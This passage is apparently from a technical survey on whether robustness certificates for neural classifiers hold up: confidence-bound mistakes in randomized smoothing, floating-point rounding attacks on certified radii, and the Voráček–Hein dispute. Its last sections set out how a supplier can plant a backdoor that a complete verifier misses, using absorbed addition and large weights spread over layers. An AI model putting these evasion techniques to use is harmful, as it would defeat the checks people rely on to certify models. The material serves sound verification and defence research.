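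A single sample of votes is enough if the program bounds every class's probability before choosing a class, an option Khilji and colleagues mention for their own procedure. With ten classes, each bound gets a tenth of the failure probability, and the largest radius for 100,000 votes falls only from 3.81σ to 3.74σ.

If 100,000 votes don't quite support the hoped-for radius, drawing another 100,000 and recalculating can make the failure probability higher than allowed. As Voráček points out, the first calculation already uses the entire allowed failure probability of 0.001. A second calculation can raise the total to 0.002, and ten can raise it to 0.01. With no limit on the number of calculations, the ordinary bound is certain to exceed the true probability eventually.

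Repeating the whole run and keeping the best result has a similar effect. With 100 runs, the chance that at least one bound is too high can reach 9.5%. The program can allow for this by dividing α by 100 in each run, which lowers the largest radius to 3.68σ.

Trying several noise levels on an image and reporting the largest radius also counts as repetition. If the product chooses the noise level separately for each input, there is a further problem, because the theorem assumes the same noise level at both inputs it compares, and a neighbouring input might get a different one.

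### Errors in published methods

The clearest documented case is the vote filter in the smoothing method AuditVotes. Its released code drops low-confidence votes and divides by the number that remain. Khilji and colleagues found label changes inside the radii certified with this filter.

Khilji and colleagues also give a one-dimensional example of the error, with a noise level of 1. The classifier returns label 0 if the noisy value is below −1 and label 1 if it is above 1, and the filter discards everything in between. At the point −0.1, about 18.4% of noisy copies get label 0 and 13.6% get label 1. Label 0 therefore has 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.191. But the setup is symmetric around 0, so the label changes there, only 0.1 away. The point 0.01, for example, has label 1 even though it is 0.11 away, well inside the supposed radius.

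The solution is to keep the discarded copies in the total and use the version of the formula with a separate runner-up:

½ × (Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) = ½ × (−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1.

This is exactly the distance to the point where the label changes. Khilji and colleagues prove that the shares among the remaining votes can't guarantee any positive radius if the filter may be arbitrary. The usual formula is still valid with these shares if the filter keeps a convex region, which contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.

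A program that skips noisy copies when the network crashes or returns an invalid number has the same error as the AuditVotes code. Counting those copies as votes against the candidate class is safe.

Another probable error is in how *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) divides the failure probability among three confidence bounds. The bounds must all hold at the same time with probability 1 − α, but the method calculates them with failure probabilities of α, α/2 and α/3, which the paper justifies by the Holm-Bonferroni correction. That correction applies to a set of hypothesis tests and sorts them by their results before assigning the thresholds. Here the assignment is fixed in advance, so the failure probabilities add up to about 1.83α. With α = 0.001, the guarantee is 99.82% instead of 99.9%.

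This error is small, and giving each bound α/3 would fix it. Only one of the three bounds requires running the classifier, so the program could instead give that bound most of α and compensate with larger samples for the other two. Figueiredo and colleagues split their failure probability correctly, giving an equal share to each of the 3M bounds they need for M clusters. They also choose the clusters on one batch and calculate the bounds on fresh samples.

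An earlier adaptive procedure, from *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, tries to certify a chosen radius with 100 votes, then with 1,000, 10,000 and finally 120,000 if the smaller samples fail. Each of the four stages uses a failure probability of α/4, so the total stays within α. The procedure therefore looks safer than Voráček's description of it as "only a heuristics" suggests. Voráček objects that it always abstains on hard images and that splitting α evenly wastes votes on easy ones. Neither problem would make a certificate false, and Voráček reports no false certificates from the procedure.

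### Adding up a whole test set

Papers usually report the share of test images that a method certifies correctly at a given radius. An image on which certification fails has to count as an abstention and stay in the total. *Robust Privacy* (2026) warns that leaving abstentions out would overstate the guarantee. If a method correctly certifies 450 of 1,000 images and abstains on 100, the share is 45%, but leaving out the abstentions would raise it to 50%.

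The reported share can also include a few images whose certificates are false. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction for this. They report 49% at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, measured on 500 images. With a further 0.001 chance of error for the test set as a whole, the correction gives a true share of at least 48.0%. It assumes that failures on different images are independent, so it does not apply if the images use the same noise samples.

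### A randomized bound

The Clopper-Pearson bound is often safer than necessary because the count can take only n + 1 values. Voráček proposes a version that uses up the failure probability exactly, based on an idea published by W. L. Stevens in 1950. The program draws a random number W between 0 and 1 and solves

P(B(n, p) > k) + W · P(B(n, p) = k) = α.

With W = 1 this is the ordinary bound, and any smaller W gives a higher one. In the example with two votes, if the true p is 0.5, the ordinary bound never exceeds it. The randomized bound exceeds it when both votes are hits and W is below 0.2. This happens with probability 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, exactly the allowed error rate. Voráček proves that no other valid bound rules out values below the true probability more often.

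For unanimous votes, the randomized bound is (α/W)^(1/n). With 100,000 votes and W = 0.5, this raises the radius from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. If W is below α, no p below 1 solves the equation, so the bound is 1 and the radius is infinite. This happens once in a thousand draws, which is within the allowed failure probability, but among 10,000 images with unanimous votes, about ten would get an infinite radius.

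The program must draw W only once. Redrawing it takes no new network runs, so someone could try 1,000 values in an instant and have a 63% chance of getting an infinite radius for any image whose votes are unanimous.

Kabaila (2013), in *On randomized confidence intervals for the binomial probability*, discusses why practitioners distrust such bounds. Two people with the same data get different answers because of a random number unrelated to the problem. Kabaila asks whether it would help if a trusted organisation issued each W from a physical source of randomness and permanently listed it in a public register with the user's name and the project. Such a register would also suit a certification agency, because it would expose anyone who asked for a second number.

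Kabaila also describes deriving the random number from the order of hits and misses, so there is no separate number to redraw. But unanimous votes have only one possible order, so this version gives the ordinary bound in the case where the radius is largest. The randomized bound adds so little for 100,000 votes that the ordinary one seems the better choice for a safety certificate.

### Confidence sequences

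Most applications only need to know whether the radius is at least some chosen value, and for many images a few hundred votes would settle that. A confidence sequence makes it safe to stop early. It provides a new lower bound as the votes come in, and with probability at least 1 − α, all of these bounds are correct at once. The program can therefore check the bound after every vote without weakening the guarantee.

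Voráček builds one such sequence from ordinary bounds. The program recalculates only when the number of votes reaches a power of two, and at 2ᵏ votes it uses a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)). These amounts never add up to more than α, because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), and in the sum all the terms after the first cancel:

(1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) + … = 1.

Between two recalculations, the latest bound remains valid, and it always uses more than half of the votes so far.

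Certifying a radius of σ requires a lower bound above Φ(1), about 0.841. Suppose every vote is a hit. After 32 votes, the failure probability is α/30 and the bound is 0.72, which is too low. After 64 votes, it is α/42 and the bound is 0.847, so the program can stop. A fixed sample of 64 votes would give a higher bound of 0.898, but it would require choosing the sample size beforehand.

Checking the votes early reduces the radius only slightly when the sample is large. After 131,072 unanimous votes, the allowed failure probability for that step is α/306 and the radius is 3.73σ, compared with 3.88σ for a fixed sample of the same size.

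Voráček's other sequence uses a betting game. For every candidate value of p, a gambler starts with one unit and bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if p were the true probability. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.001, the program can therefore rule out a value of p if its gambler's wealth reaches 1,000 units.

The gambler doesn't know the true probability and has to estimate it from earlier votes. After H hits in t votes, the gambler bets (H + ½)/(t + 1) of the money on a hit. The added half prevents the gambler from staking everything on one outcome and going bankrupt. The bets don't depend on p, so the program needs to record only one series of bets and can find the lower bound by binary search. With unanimous votes, this sequence certifies a radius of σ after 55 votes and 3.65σ after 100,000.

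Voráček compared both sequences with the four-stage procedure on CIFAR-10 at noise level 1. The table shows the average number of votes needed to decide whether an image has the target radius, for one network and a retrained copy.

| Network | Target radius | Four-stage procedure | Recalculated bounds | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| Original | 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
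| Original | 2 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |
| Retrained | 0.5 | 4,150 | 2,665 | 2,206 |
| Retrained | 1.25 | 2,266 | 1,674 | 1,665 |
| Retrained | 2 | 4,760 | 3,717 | 3,932 |

Betting needed between 17% and 73% fewer votes than the four-stage procedure, and all three methods needed far fewer than the usual 100,000. The column for recalculated bounds uses a variant that recalculates each time the sample grows by 10%, with a matching schedule of failure probabilities, so the figures for the doubling schedule would differ somewhat.

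These averages include many easy images. When the true class probability is very close to the one the target radius requires, the number of votes can grow without limit. A program can cap the number of votes and abstain at the cap, which keeps the certificates sound.

A program that uses a confidence sequence can validly draw more votes after a disappointing result, as long as it continues the same sequence. Starting a new sequence and keeping the better of the two results can still double the failure probability.

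## Computing the radius and testing claimed counterexamples

CERTIFY ends by converting the lower confidence bound into a radius, σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). The slope of Φ⁻¹ grows without limit as the bound approaches 1, so rounding the bound up slightly can make the radius much too large.

### From the bound to the radius

If all 100,000 votes go to the candidate class, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ. In half precision, the largest number below 1 is about 0.9995. The bound is closer to 1, so it rounds to 1, and Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite. The program would then certify that no change to the image can alter the answer. In single precision, numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the radius stays at 3.81σ.

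In half precision, every bound above about 0.99976 rounds to 1, and reaching a bound that high takes only about 28,300 unanimous votes. Rounding smaller bounds causes finite errors in the radius. For example, a bound of 0.9993 supports a radius of 3.19σ, but it rounds up to 0.99951, which gives 3.30σ.

Storing the remaining probability, 1 − bound, avoids most of this, because floating-point numbers are much denser near 0 than near 1. For 100,000 unanimous votes, this probability is about 0.00007, and half precision stores it to within 0.1%. The radius is −σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − bound), so rounding the stored probability up can only make the radius smaller.

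Python's statistics routines normally work in double precision, and no published certificate seems to contain the half-precision error. Rounding the printed radius up is a more likely mistake. With σ = 0.5, the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify is 1.9058, and printing it as 1.91 overstates it by 0.004. That is far more than any error in double-precision arithmetic, so a program should round the printed radius down.

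### The rounding search

Even in double precision, the computed radius can be slightly larger than the true one. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jiankai Jin, Olga Ohrimenko and Benjamin Rubinstein describe a rounding search that looks for counterexamples at distances between the two.

The search is easiest to follow for a linear classifier, which computes a score w·x + b from the input x and uses its sign to pick one of two classes. The certified radius is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, the exact distance from x to the decision boundary, where the score is zero. Some inputs just beyond that distance are assigned the other class, so any overestimate of the radius makes the certificate false.

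The search has four steps:

1. Find the direction in which the boundary is closest. For a linear classifier, this is w or −w.
2. Move from x in that direction by exactly the computed radius.
3. Replace each coordinate of this step, at random, with a neighbouring floating-point number. For example, (1.0, 1.0) can become (0.9999999999999999, 1.0000000000000002).
4. Check whether the answer changes and whether the altered step is still no longer than the computed radius.

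The third step matters because the gap is often so narrow that the first point tried misses it. The published search can move each coordinate by up to two floating-point numbers in either direction. With 100 coordinates, this gives 5¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹, so the program tries a random selection.

Measuring the length of a step also involves rounding, so Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein use two threat models, or definitions of a successful attack. In the weak model, the step's length as computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic must not exceed the computed radius, while in the strong model the true length must not exceed it. The program can't calculate the true length exactly, so it uses a guaranteed upper bound.

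Suppose a classifier has two inputs, u and v, and returns B if u + 3v is at least 4.5 and A otherwise. At (0, 0) it returns A, and the boundary is 4.5/√10 ≈ 1.423 away. In the toy 8-bit format, √10 rounds down to 3.125, and 4.5/3.125 = 1.44 rounds to 1.4375. The computed radius is too large by about 0.014.

Moving 1.4375 straight towards the boundary leads to about (0.455, 1.364), which rounds to (0.453125, 1.375), where the classifier returns B. The true distance to the rounded point is 1.448, which exceeds the computed radius, but the toy arithmetic gives 1.4375. The attack therefore succeeds in the weak model and fails in the strong one.

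Lowering u by three floating-point steps gives (0.40625, 1.375), where the answer is still B. The true distance is now 1.434, so this point is a counterexample in both models.

For a neural network with ReLUs, the search gets its direction from a linear classifier that matches the network exactly near the current point. Such a network is linear in any region where the same units stay active, so the program can build this classifier by setting the weights leaving the inactive units to zero and multiplying the weight matrices together. It moves the image by 10⁻⁵ in the direction the classifier indicates, then recalculates the direction because other units may have become active.

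### How often the attacks succeeded

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein first tested linear classifiers with random weights. For each number of inputs up to 100, they generated 10,000 classifiers and attacked one random point for each. They then trained 45 linear support vector machines, one for each pair of digits in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A linear support vector machine is a linear classifier trained to keep the two classes as far from its boundary as possible.

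They also tested two verifiers for neural networks. β-CROWN bounds a network's outputs layer by layer. The other turns the network into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and passes it to a commercial solver. These verifiers only accept or reject a given radius, so the attack worked in reverse. It first found an altered image that the network classified differently, then ran the verifier on a radius equal to that image's distance from the original.

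| Target | Success, weak model | Success, strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | about 50% | about 5% |
| MNIST support vector machines, highest rate | 23.24% | 0.16% |
| β-CROWN, network with one hidden unit | 53 of 2,078 (2.6%) | – |
| Mixed-integer verifier, ordinarily trained network | 1,531 of 9,671 (15.8%) | – |
| Mixed-integer verifier, network with only positive hidden weights | 5,108 of 8,406 (60.8%) | – |

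All of these rates should be zero. In the weak model, the search broke at least one certificate for 44 of the 45 support vector machines, and the one that separates 1 from 5 had the highest rate. In the strong model, the search succeeded for only 11 of the 45. A rate of 0.16% is about three images out of roughly 2,000. Most of the successes in the weak model therefore seem to depend on rounding in the length of the step as well as in the radius.

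The errors are tiny for the support vector machines, and the altered pixels have fractional values, so saving the picture in an ordinary 8-bit format would destroy the counterexample.

The result for the ordinarily trained network is more notable because the network's weights have no special structure. It has 100 hidden units and classifies 96.73% of validation images correctly. But Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein attacked it only in the weak model. The solver's tolerance for small constraint violations may also explain some of the successes, because each 10⁻⁵ step can carry an image further past the boundary than rounding alone would explain.

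For random linear classifiers, the weak success rate rises with the number of inputs and then levels off at about 50%, in both single and double precision. An early version of *Getting a-Round Guarantees* suggested that this happened because the search covered a shrinking share of the possible neighbours. For the later version, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein compared the computed radii with much more accurate ones. The errors were around 10⁻¹⁵, and the share of radii that were too large also levelled off at about 50%.

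Their explanation is that rounding is about as likely to push the radius up as down, and the attack has a gap to exploit only when the radius is too large. More precision shrinks the gap but doesn't change how often it occurs. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the weak model can also succeed when the step's length rounds down. That may be why some measured rates are slightly above 50%.

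### Why subtracting a small margin is not enough

Subtracting a small constant such as 0.000001 from every radius would stop most of the attacks above, but no single constant works for every classifier. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein constructed linear classifiers with up to 1,000 inputs, in which every weight is 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ and the bias b and all the inputs are 3.3 × 10⁹. The error in the radius reaches about 1,000 for these classifiers. They also report that attacks can still succeed after subtracting 0.1.

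The error of 1,000 in this example is no more than roughly one part in 10¹³ of the correct radius, which is between about 3 × 10¹⁶ and 2 × 10¹⁷ because the weights are so small. For a linear classifier with pixel values between 0 and 1 and weights of ordinary size, the error is many orders of magnitude below 0.1.

Subtracting a fixed percentage of the radius would cover the constructed classifiers, but it fails when large numbers cancel. The early version of *Getting a-Round Guarantees* gives the example 2 × 10⁻³⁰ + 10³⁰ − 10³⁰ − 10⁻³⁰, evaluated from left to right. The exact answer is 10⁻³⁰, but double precision gives −10⁻³⁰ because adding 10³⁰ rounds away the first number. A classifier score computed this way would have the wrong sign.

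A safe margin therefore has to come from the calculation itself.

### Rounded interval arithmetic

Rounded interval arithmetic replaces every number with a lower and an upper limit. If a lies in [a₁, a₂] and b in [b₁, b₂], the basic rules are:

- a + b lies in [a₁ + b₁, a₂ + b₂].
- a − b lies in [a₁ − b₂, a₂ − b₁].
- a × b lies between the smallest and the largest of the four products a₁b₁, a₁b₂, a₂b₁ and a₂b₂.
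- a ÷ b lies in [a₁/b₂, a₂/b₁] if all the limits are positive.

The program rounds both limits outwards after each operation and, at the end, certifies only the lower limit of the radius.

In the toy example, √10 lies between the neighbouring numbers 3.125 and 3.25. The lower limit of the radius is 4.5/3.25 ≈ 1.385, which rounds down to 1.375. The upper limit is 4.5/3.125 = 1.44, which rounds up to 1.5. The correct radius, 1.423, lies between them, and the program certifies 1.375.

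A safe radius needs an upper bound on the norm, because the radius gets larger as the norm gets smaller. Rounding every result down, without intervals, would therefore not be enough. The program would round √10 down to 3.125 and 1.44 down to 1.4375, which is the same false radius as before.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein prove that this repair works for any certification method that is sound in real arithmetic, provided every operation has a safe interval version. They applied it to the random linear classifiers with PyInterval, a Python library that also covers square roots, exponentials and logarithms. The success rate fell to 0% in both threat models and for every number of inputs. They left building it into the neural network verifiers to future work.

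For smoothing, the vote count is a whole number, so the intervals only have to cover the confidence bound and the radius formula. A program can also do without a safe version of Φ⁻¹ by taking the library's radius r, reducing it slightly, and calculating an upper limit for Φ(r/σ). If this limit is no larger than a safe lower limit for the confidence bound, the reduced r is safe. Otherwise, the program reduces r further and checks again.

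The certificate fails for the deployed toy classifier because the certifier's intervals do not cover the classifier's own rounding. The point (0.40625, 1.3125) is 1.374 from the origin, inside the safe radius of 1.375. The exact value of u + 3v there is about 4.34, so the ideal classifier correctly returns A, as certified. In the toy format, 3 × 1.3125 = 3.9375 rounds to 4. Adding 0.40625 gives about 4.41, which rounds to 4.5, so the deployed classifier returns B.

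### The disputed attack on randomized smoothing

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein also attacked smoothing certificates and reported success rates of up to 21.11%, although the failure probability was 0.001. They used 2,115 test images and a small network that distinguishes the digits 0 and 1. For each image, they searched for a change that altered the base classifier's answer and tried 1,000 floating-point neighbours of that change on the smoothed classifier. The attack counted as a success if any neighbour lay within the certified radius and changed the majority vote.

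Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the attack on smoothing, and they raise two objections to it. First, a majority vote over a finite sample does not establish what the smoothed classifier returns, because the wrong class can win by chance when the true probabilities are close. Second, the search tries many candidates, which makes such a chance result more likely.

These objections are convincing. Suppose the original class still has a probability of 60% at some point, so the smoothed classifier's answer there hasn't changed. With 100 votes, another class wins a majority about 1.7% of the time. The 1,000 neighbours differ only in their last bits, so for an ordinary network they are practically the same image. If each gets fresh noise, trying them all amounts to repeating the same 100-vote count 1,000 times, and another class would win about 17 of those counts. With 10,000 votes per candidate,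 another class would practically never win a majority at this point.

The success rates do fall sharply when the number of votes rises. The noise levels in this table are on the 0–1 intensity scale.

| Noise level σ | Successes with 100 votes | Rate | Successes with 10,000 votes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 2,111 | 0.24% | 1 of 2,115 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 182 of 2,066 | 8.81% | 8 of 2,113 | 0.38% |
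| 5 | 273 of 1,606 | 17.00% | 54 of 2,109 | 2.56% |
| 7 | 220 of 1,042 | 21.11% | 99 of 2,066 | 4.79% |

A real rounding effect should not shrink like this, because a larger sample usually gives a larger certified radius, which would leave more room for true counterexamples. Sampling error more likely explains most of the successes, including many of those that remain at 10,000 votes, since some candidates probably lie very close to the smoothed classifier's boundary.

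Voráček and Hein were apparently responding to the early version of the paper, which reported lower rates but used the same majority vote. In that version, the rate on CIFAR-10 at noise level 0.5 rose with the number of votes, from 0.4% at 100 votes to 1.9% at 1,000 and 2.2% at 10,000. Chance could have produced this rise, even though it appears to be evidence against sampling error.

The early search moved every candidate to the edge of the certified region and tried 10,000 neighbours. Larger samples also let the program certify images with close votes, on which it would otherwise abstain. If an image has a class probability of 0.6, 10,000 votes typically give a lower bound of about 0.585. For the worst-case base classifier, the original class then has a probability of about 0.516 at the edge, and it loses about one in 1,000 votes of 10,000 samples each. A search of 10,000 neighbours would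 therefore find about ten wrong majorities, even though the certificate is true.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein do not seem to have replied directly to the objections. The early version of *Getting a-Round Guarantees* already advised caution because smoothing certificates have their own failure probability. The closest thing to a reply is in the later version's list of limitations, which says that they did not study how the success rate relates to that failure probability.

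Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) address the same difficulty from the attacker's side in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*. A sampled smoothed classifier can answer differently each time it is called on an input near its boundary, so they count an input as adversarial only if the sampled classifier misclassifies it with at least a chosen probability. If that probability is 80% and the classifier takes 100 votes, the wrong class needs an expected vote share of about 55%.

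Maho and colleagues tested three established attacks on 200 ImageNet images. The altered images they found were at least 30 times the certified radius away from the originals. These attacks weren't designed to find rounding errors, so the results give little evidence about errors in the last few bits, but they show that ordinary attacks on smoothing are usually far from breaking a certificate.

### How to test a claimed counterexample

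Suppose a certificate states that the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere within r of x, and someone claims that it returns B at a point x′ inside that radius. Four requirements would make the claim convincing:

1. Bound the distance exactly. Every floating-point number is a fraction, so a program can add up the squared differences between x and x′ in exact arithmetic and compare the total with r². This needs no square root and involves no rounding.
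2. Fix x′ before drawing the noise for the test. The votes that picked it out of thousands of candidates can't also serve as evidence for it.
3. Calculate a confidence bound at x′ as well. Among the votes for A or B, the lower bound on B's share has to be above one half.
4. Divide the allowed error probability by the number of candidates that get this test.

With 100 votes and an error probability of 0.001, B needs at least 66 votes to meet the third requirement. If A and B were equally likely, B would get 65 or more votes with a probability of 0.0018, which is too high, and 66 or more with a probability of 0.0009. B would get a simple majority, 51 or more votes, 46% of the time.

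| Candidates tested | Error probability for each | Votes needed out of 100 | Share needed with 10,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 66 | 51.6% |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 69 | 51.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 74 | 52.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.0000001 | 76 | 52.6% |

The approach that takes the least computation is to search with small samples, pick the most promising candidate, and test only that one with a large fresh sample. The threshold for a single candidate then applies, no matter how many candidates the search considered. If the first choice fails and the tester moves on to the next, both count as tests.

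The counterexample to Voráček and Hein's nine-line program would pass the test easily. Out of 100,000 votes, the wrong class would need about 50,500, and it gets around 54,000. Because the counterexample comes from a formula, the test needs no correction for a search.

A confirmed counterexample shows that one certificate is false, but even a sound smoothing procedure may occasionally issue a false certificate. Among 2,115 certificates with a failure probability of 0.001 each, about two would be false on average. If the images use independent noise, the probability of nine or more false certificates is below 0.001, so finding that many would be good evidence of a fault in the procedure. To check a single image, one can certify it again with fresh noise and a much smaller failure probability. If the new radius still contains the counterexample, bad luck in the first sample is no longer a plausible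 explanation.

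## Verified networks that behave differently when deployed

A deterministic verifier derives its certificate from the network's weights, so the certificate covers only the calculation that the verifier models. Unlike in randomized smoothing, the proof therefore does not cover a deployed network that rounds differently.

For ordinary networks, rounding errors seem to matter only when two classes have almost the same score. But a supplier who wants to deceive a verifier can build a network in which one rounding error reverses the answer.

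### Complete and incomplete verifiers

The verifiers in this section use L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. With a radius of 0.1, an attacker can change every pixel by up to 0.1 on the 0–1 scale. The verifier has to show that the original class keeps the highest score throughout this region. The margin is that class's score minus the highest other score, and the certificate is true if the margin stays above zero.

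A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves that the network is robust or returns a counterexample. An incomplete verifier is faster because it uses loose bounds on each layer's output. It issues a certificate if these bounds keep the margin above zero, and otherwise gives no answer. Both descriptions assume exact arithmetic.

Two of the main studies attack MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses a mixed-integer program. Its usual solver works in double precision.

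### Ordinary networks at the edge of the certified region

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) looked for false certificates on networks that nobody had tampered with. Jia and Rinard trained two small networks to resist attacks, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, each with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. MIPVerify certified 94.63% of MNIST images at a radius of 0.1 and 44.73% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 2/255.

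Rounding changes the scores of such networks by very little, so an attack needs an image whose smallest margin within the certified region is almost zero. Jia and Rinard made such images by dimming ordinary ones:

1. Multiply all the pixel values of a certified test image by a factor below 1. Search for a factor at which MIPVerify still certifies the image, although it refuses at a factor about 10⁻⁷ lower.
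2. Use the verifier to find the altered image within the radius that has the smallest margin.
3. Add random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of the altered image, and keep those that reduce the margin in the deployed execution. Repeat this up to 1,000 times without leaving the certified region.

The last step resembles the rounding search described earlier, but it exploits rounding in the network's scores instead of the radius. It must run separately for each implementation, because each one rounds differently. Jia and Rinard tried five ways of running the convolutional layers in PyTorch, with 32 images from each dataset. The table shows the number of images, out of 32, for which they found a counterexample.

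| Implementation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, PyTorch default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd method, which is faster but less accurate, was the easiest to attack. Many attacks failed because the verifier ran out of time before it found an image close enough to the edge. The margin after the second step was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ in 35 cases, and the attack succeeded in all of them. In 18 of these, the deployed network gave the wrong answer before the random search began.

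Jia and Rinard chose the brightness of each image so that its certificate would only just hold, so these rates don't estimate how many ordinary certificates are false. They did not report a counterexample for any of the original images. A photograph would rarely fall within 10⁻⁷ of the point where the verifier's result changes.

CROWN, an incomplete verifier that bounds the scores layer by layer, was harder to attack in this way. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. Its wide bounds act as an accidental safety margin. Jia and Rinard considered giving a complete verifier a similar margin by checking a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. They rejected this because, as with the fixed margins in the previous section, the error can sometimes be much larger than the margin. Other researchers had already seen MIPVerify return invalid numbers for networks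 with some weights removed.

A deep-learning compiler rewrites a network to run faster on a particular machine, for example by merging two layers into one. If the verifier checks the original file but the product runs the compiled version, the certificate applies to a different calculation. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared three networks with their compiled versions, using three compilers and two types of processor. The scores differed by about 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶, and the labels agreed on all 100 test images drawn for each network.

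They then searched 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, for inputs where the two highest scores almost tie. For 31 of the models, they found inputs that the compiled version labels differently from the original. So ordinary networks are affected, but mostly on inputs that someone has searched for. A verifier that required a reasonable margin would not certify such inputs.

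### A trigger that the verifier cannot see

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack by a supplier who designs the network. The attack uses absorbed addition, the loss of a small number when a program adds it to a much larger one. In the earlier example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, the 1 disappears this way unless the program does the subtraction first.

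Their smallest network takes one number x between 0 and 1 and contains a unit C that calculates

C = max(0, ωB − ω + 1),

where ω is at least 2⁵⁴. An earlier unit supplies B, which is 1 if x is at most 0.5 and smaller otherwise. In exact arithmetic, C is therefore 1 for x up to 0.5. Just above 0.5, ωB − ω becomes hugely negative, and C drops to 0. The network's answer depends on C, so it changes at 0.5.

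The deployed network adds the 1 last, which gives the correct result. The solver inside MIPVerify can use a different order, and if it adds the 1 to ω before subtracting ω, the 1 is lost to rounding. C then appears to be 0 everywhere, so the network appears to give the same answer for every input. Zombori and colleagues tested 8,500 combinations of ω and a second weight with three different solvers, and MIPVerify wrongly certified the whole input range every time.

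Weights as large as 2⁵⁴ would look suspicious, but an attacker can spread ω over many layers as a product of smaller weights. The average weight then needs to be only about 6.5 with 20 layers, or 2.1 with 50. For ω = 2⁵⁴, between 92% and 99% of networks built this way deceived the verifier with all three solvers. For larger values of ω, all of them did.

This switch was then built into a working MNIST classifier as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger turns on. The top-left pixel is black in every MNIST image, and the backdoor turns on when that pixel is brighter than 0.05. The network then shifts its answer up by one digit, so a 3 becomes a 4 and a 9 becomes a 0.

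At a radius of 0.1, an attacker can set the pixel that triggers the backdoor in any image. Every certificate for a correctly classified image is therefore false, and the verifier should report an error rate of 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the classifier without the backdoor.

Zombori and colleagues also ran quick tests on other verifiers, without tuning them. Neurify declared all 1,000 test images safe, although infinite and invalid values among its bounds suggest a software fault may have contributed. Of 980 images, Nnenum declared 180 safe and RefinePoly 33, and both were inconclusive on the rest. ReluVal, which uses interval arithmetic, correctly found counterexamples for the smallest network but could not process the larger one.

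ReluVal's result makes sense, because rounded interval arithmetic does not lose the 1. With ω = 2⁵⁴, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 4 apart, so ω + 1 lies in [ω, ω + 4]. Subtracting ω leaves [0, 4], so the verifier cannot conclude that C is always 0. The attack depends on a verifier that miscalculates even the ideal network.

Ordinary attack programs can find this backdoor. Zombori and colleagues tried two, and one succeeded on more than 90% of images and the other on more than 30%. But when they changed the trigger to a pattern of light and dark pixels in a 3 × 3 corner, both success rates fell to their levels on the clean classifier, below 3%, so testing can't replace a sound verifier here.

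### Making the large weights miss each other

As a simple defence, Zombori and colleagues propose randomly changing every weight by up to a billionth of its value before verification. This barely affects an ordinary network. The clean MNIST classifier kept its accuracy of 98.11%, and its verification results did not change for any test image.

In the network with the backdoor, the two large weights no longer cancel. They now differ by millions, so the 1 becomes irrelevant. About half the time the difference is negative, so C is always 0 and the backdoor never activates. Otherwise the backdoor still works, but C is so large when the trigger is on that the verifier detects it. In one such test, MIPVerify revealed the backdoor for 98.3% of test images.

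The backdoor may be off in the copy the agency checks and on in the one the supplier sells, so the agency should certify the altered copy and require the supplier to use it. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to get around this defence.

### Networks that detect where they are running

A certificate can be correct for the ideal network and false for the deployed one, as with the toy classifier in the previous section. Jia and Rinard built an early example for CROWN. Their network has random weights, and its two output scores are a unit u and the constant 10⁻⁷. They chose the bias of u so that its input should never rise above zero. The value of u should therefore always be 0 and the constant should always be the higher score, and CROWN certified the network.

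In the deployed network, rounding errors can raise u above 10⁻⁷ and change the answer. Jia and Rinard found inputs that cause this in all five implementations. They point out that the network could multiply its scores by 10⁷ and limit them to between −2 and 2, so that a rounding error looks like an ordinary difference between two classes. Splitting the multiplication across several layers that each multiply by 10 would make the large factor less obvious.

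Szász and colleagues turned this kind of mismatch into a general argument against existing verifiers. In their terms, rounded interval arithmetic gives theoretical soundness, because it bounds the exact output, but not practical soundness, because it can miss the output of the deployed execution. In the toy format, for example, 8 + 0.25 rounds back to 8, so the computed sum of 8, 0.25 and 0.25 depends on the order, although the exact sum is always 8.5:

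| Order of addition | Computed result | Rounded interval |
|---|---|---|
| (8 + 0.25) + 0.25 | 8 | [8, 9] |
| 8 + (0.25 + 0.25) | 8.5 | [8.5, 8.5] |

Both intervals contain the exact sum, so both are theoretically sound. But if the verifier adds the small numbers first and the deployed network adds from left to right, the verifier gives 8.5 as the only possible result, while the network computes 8.

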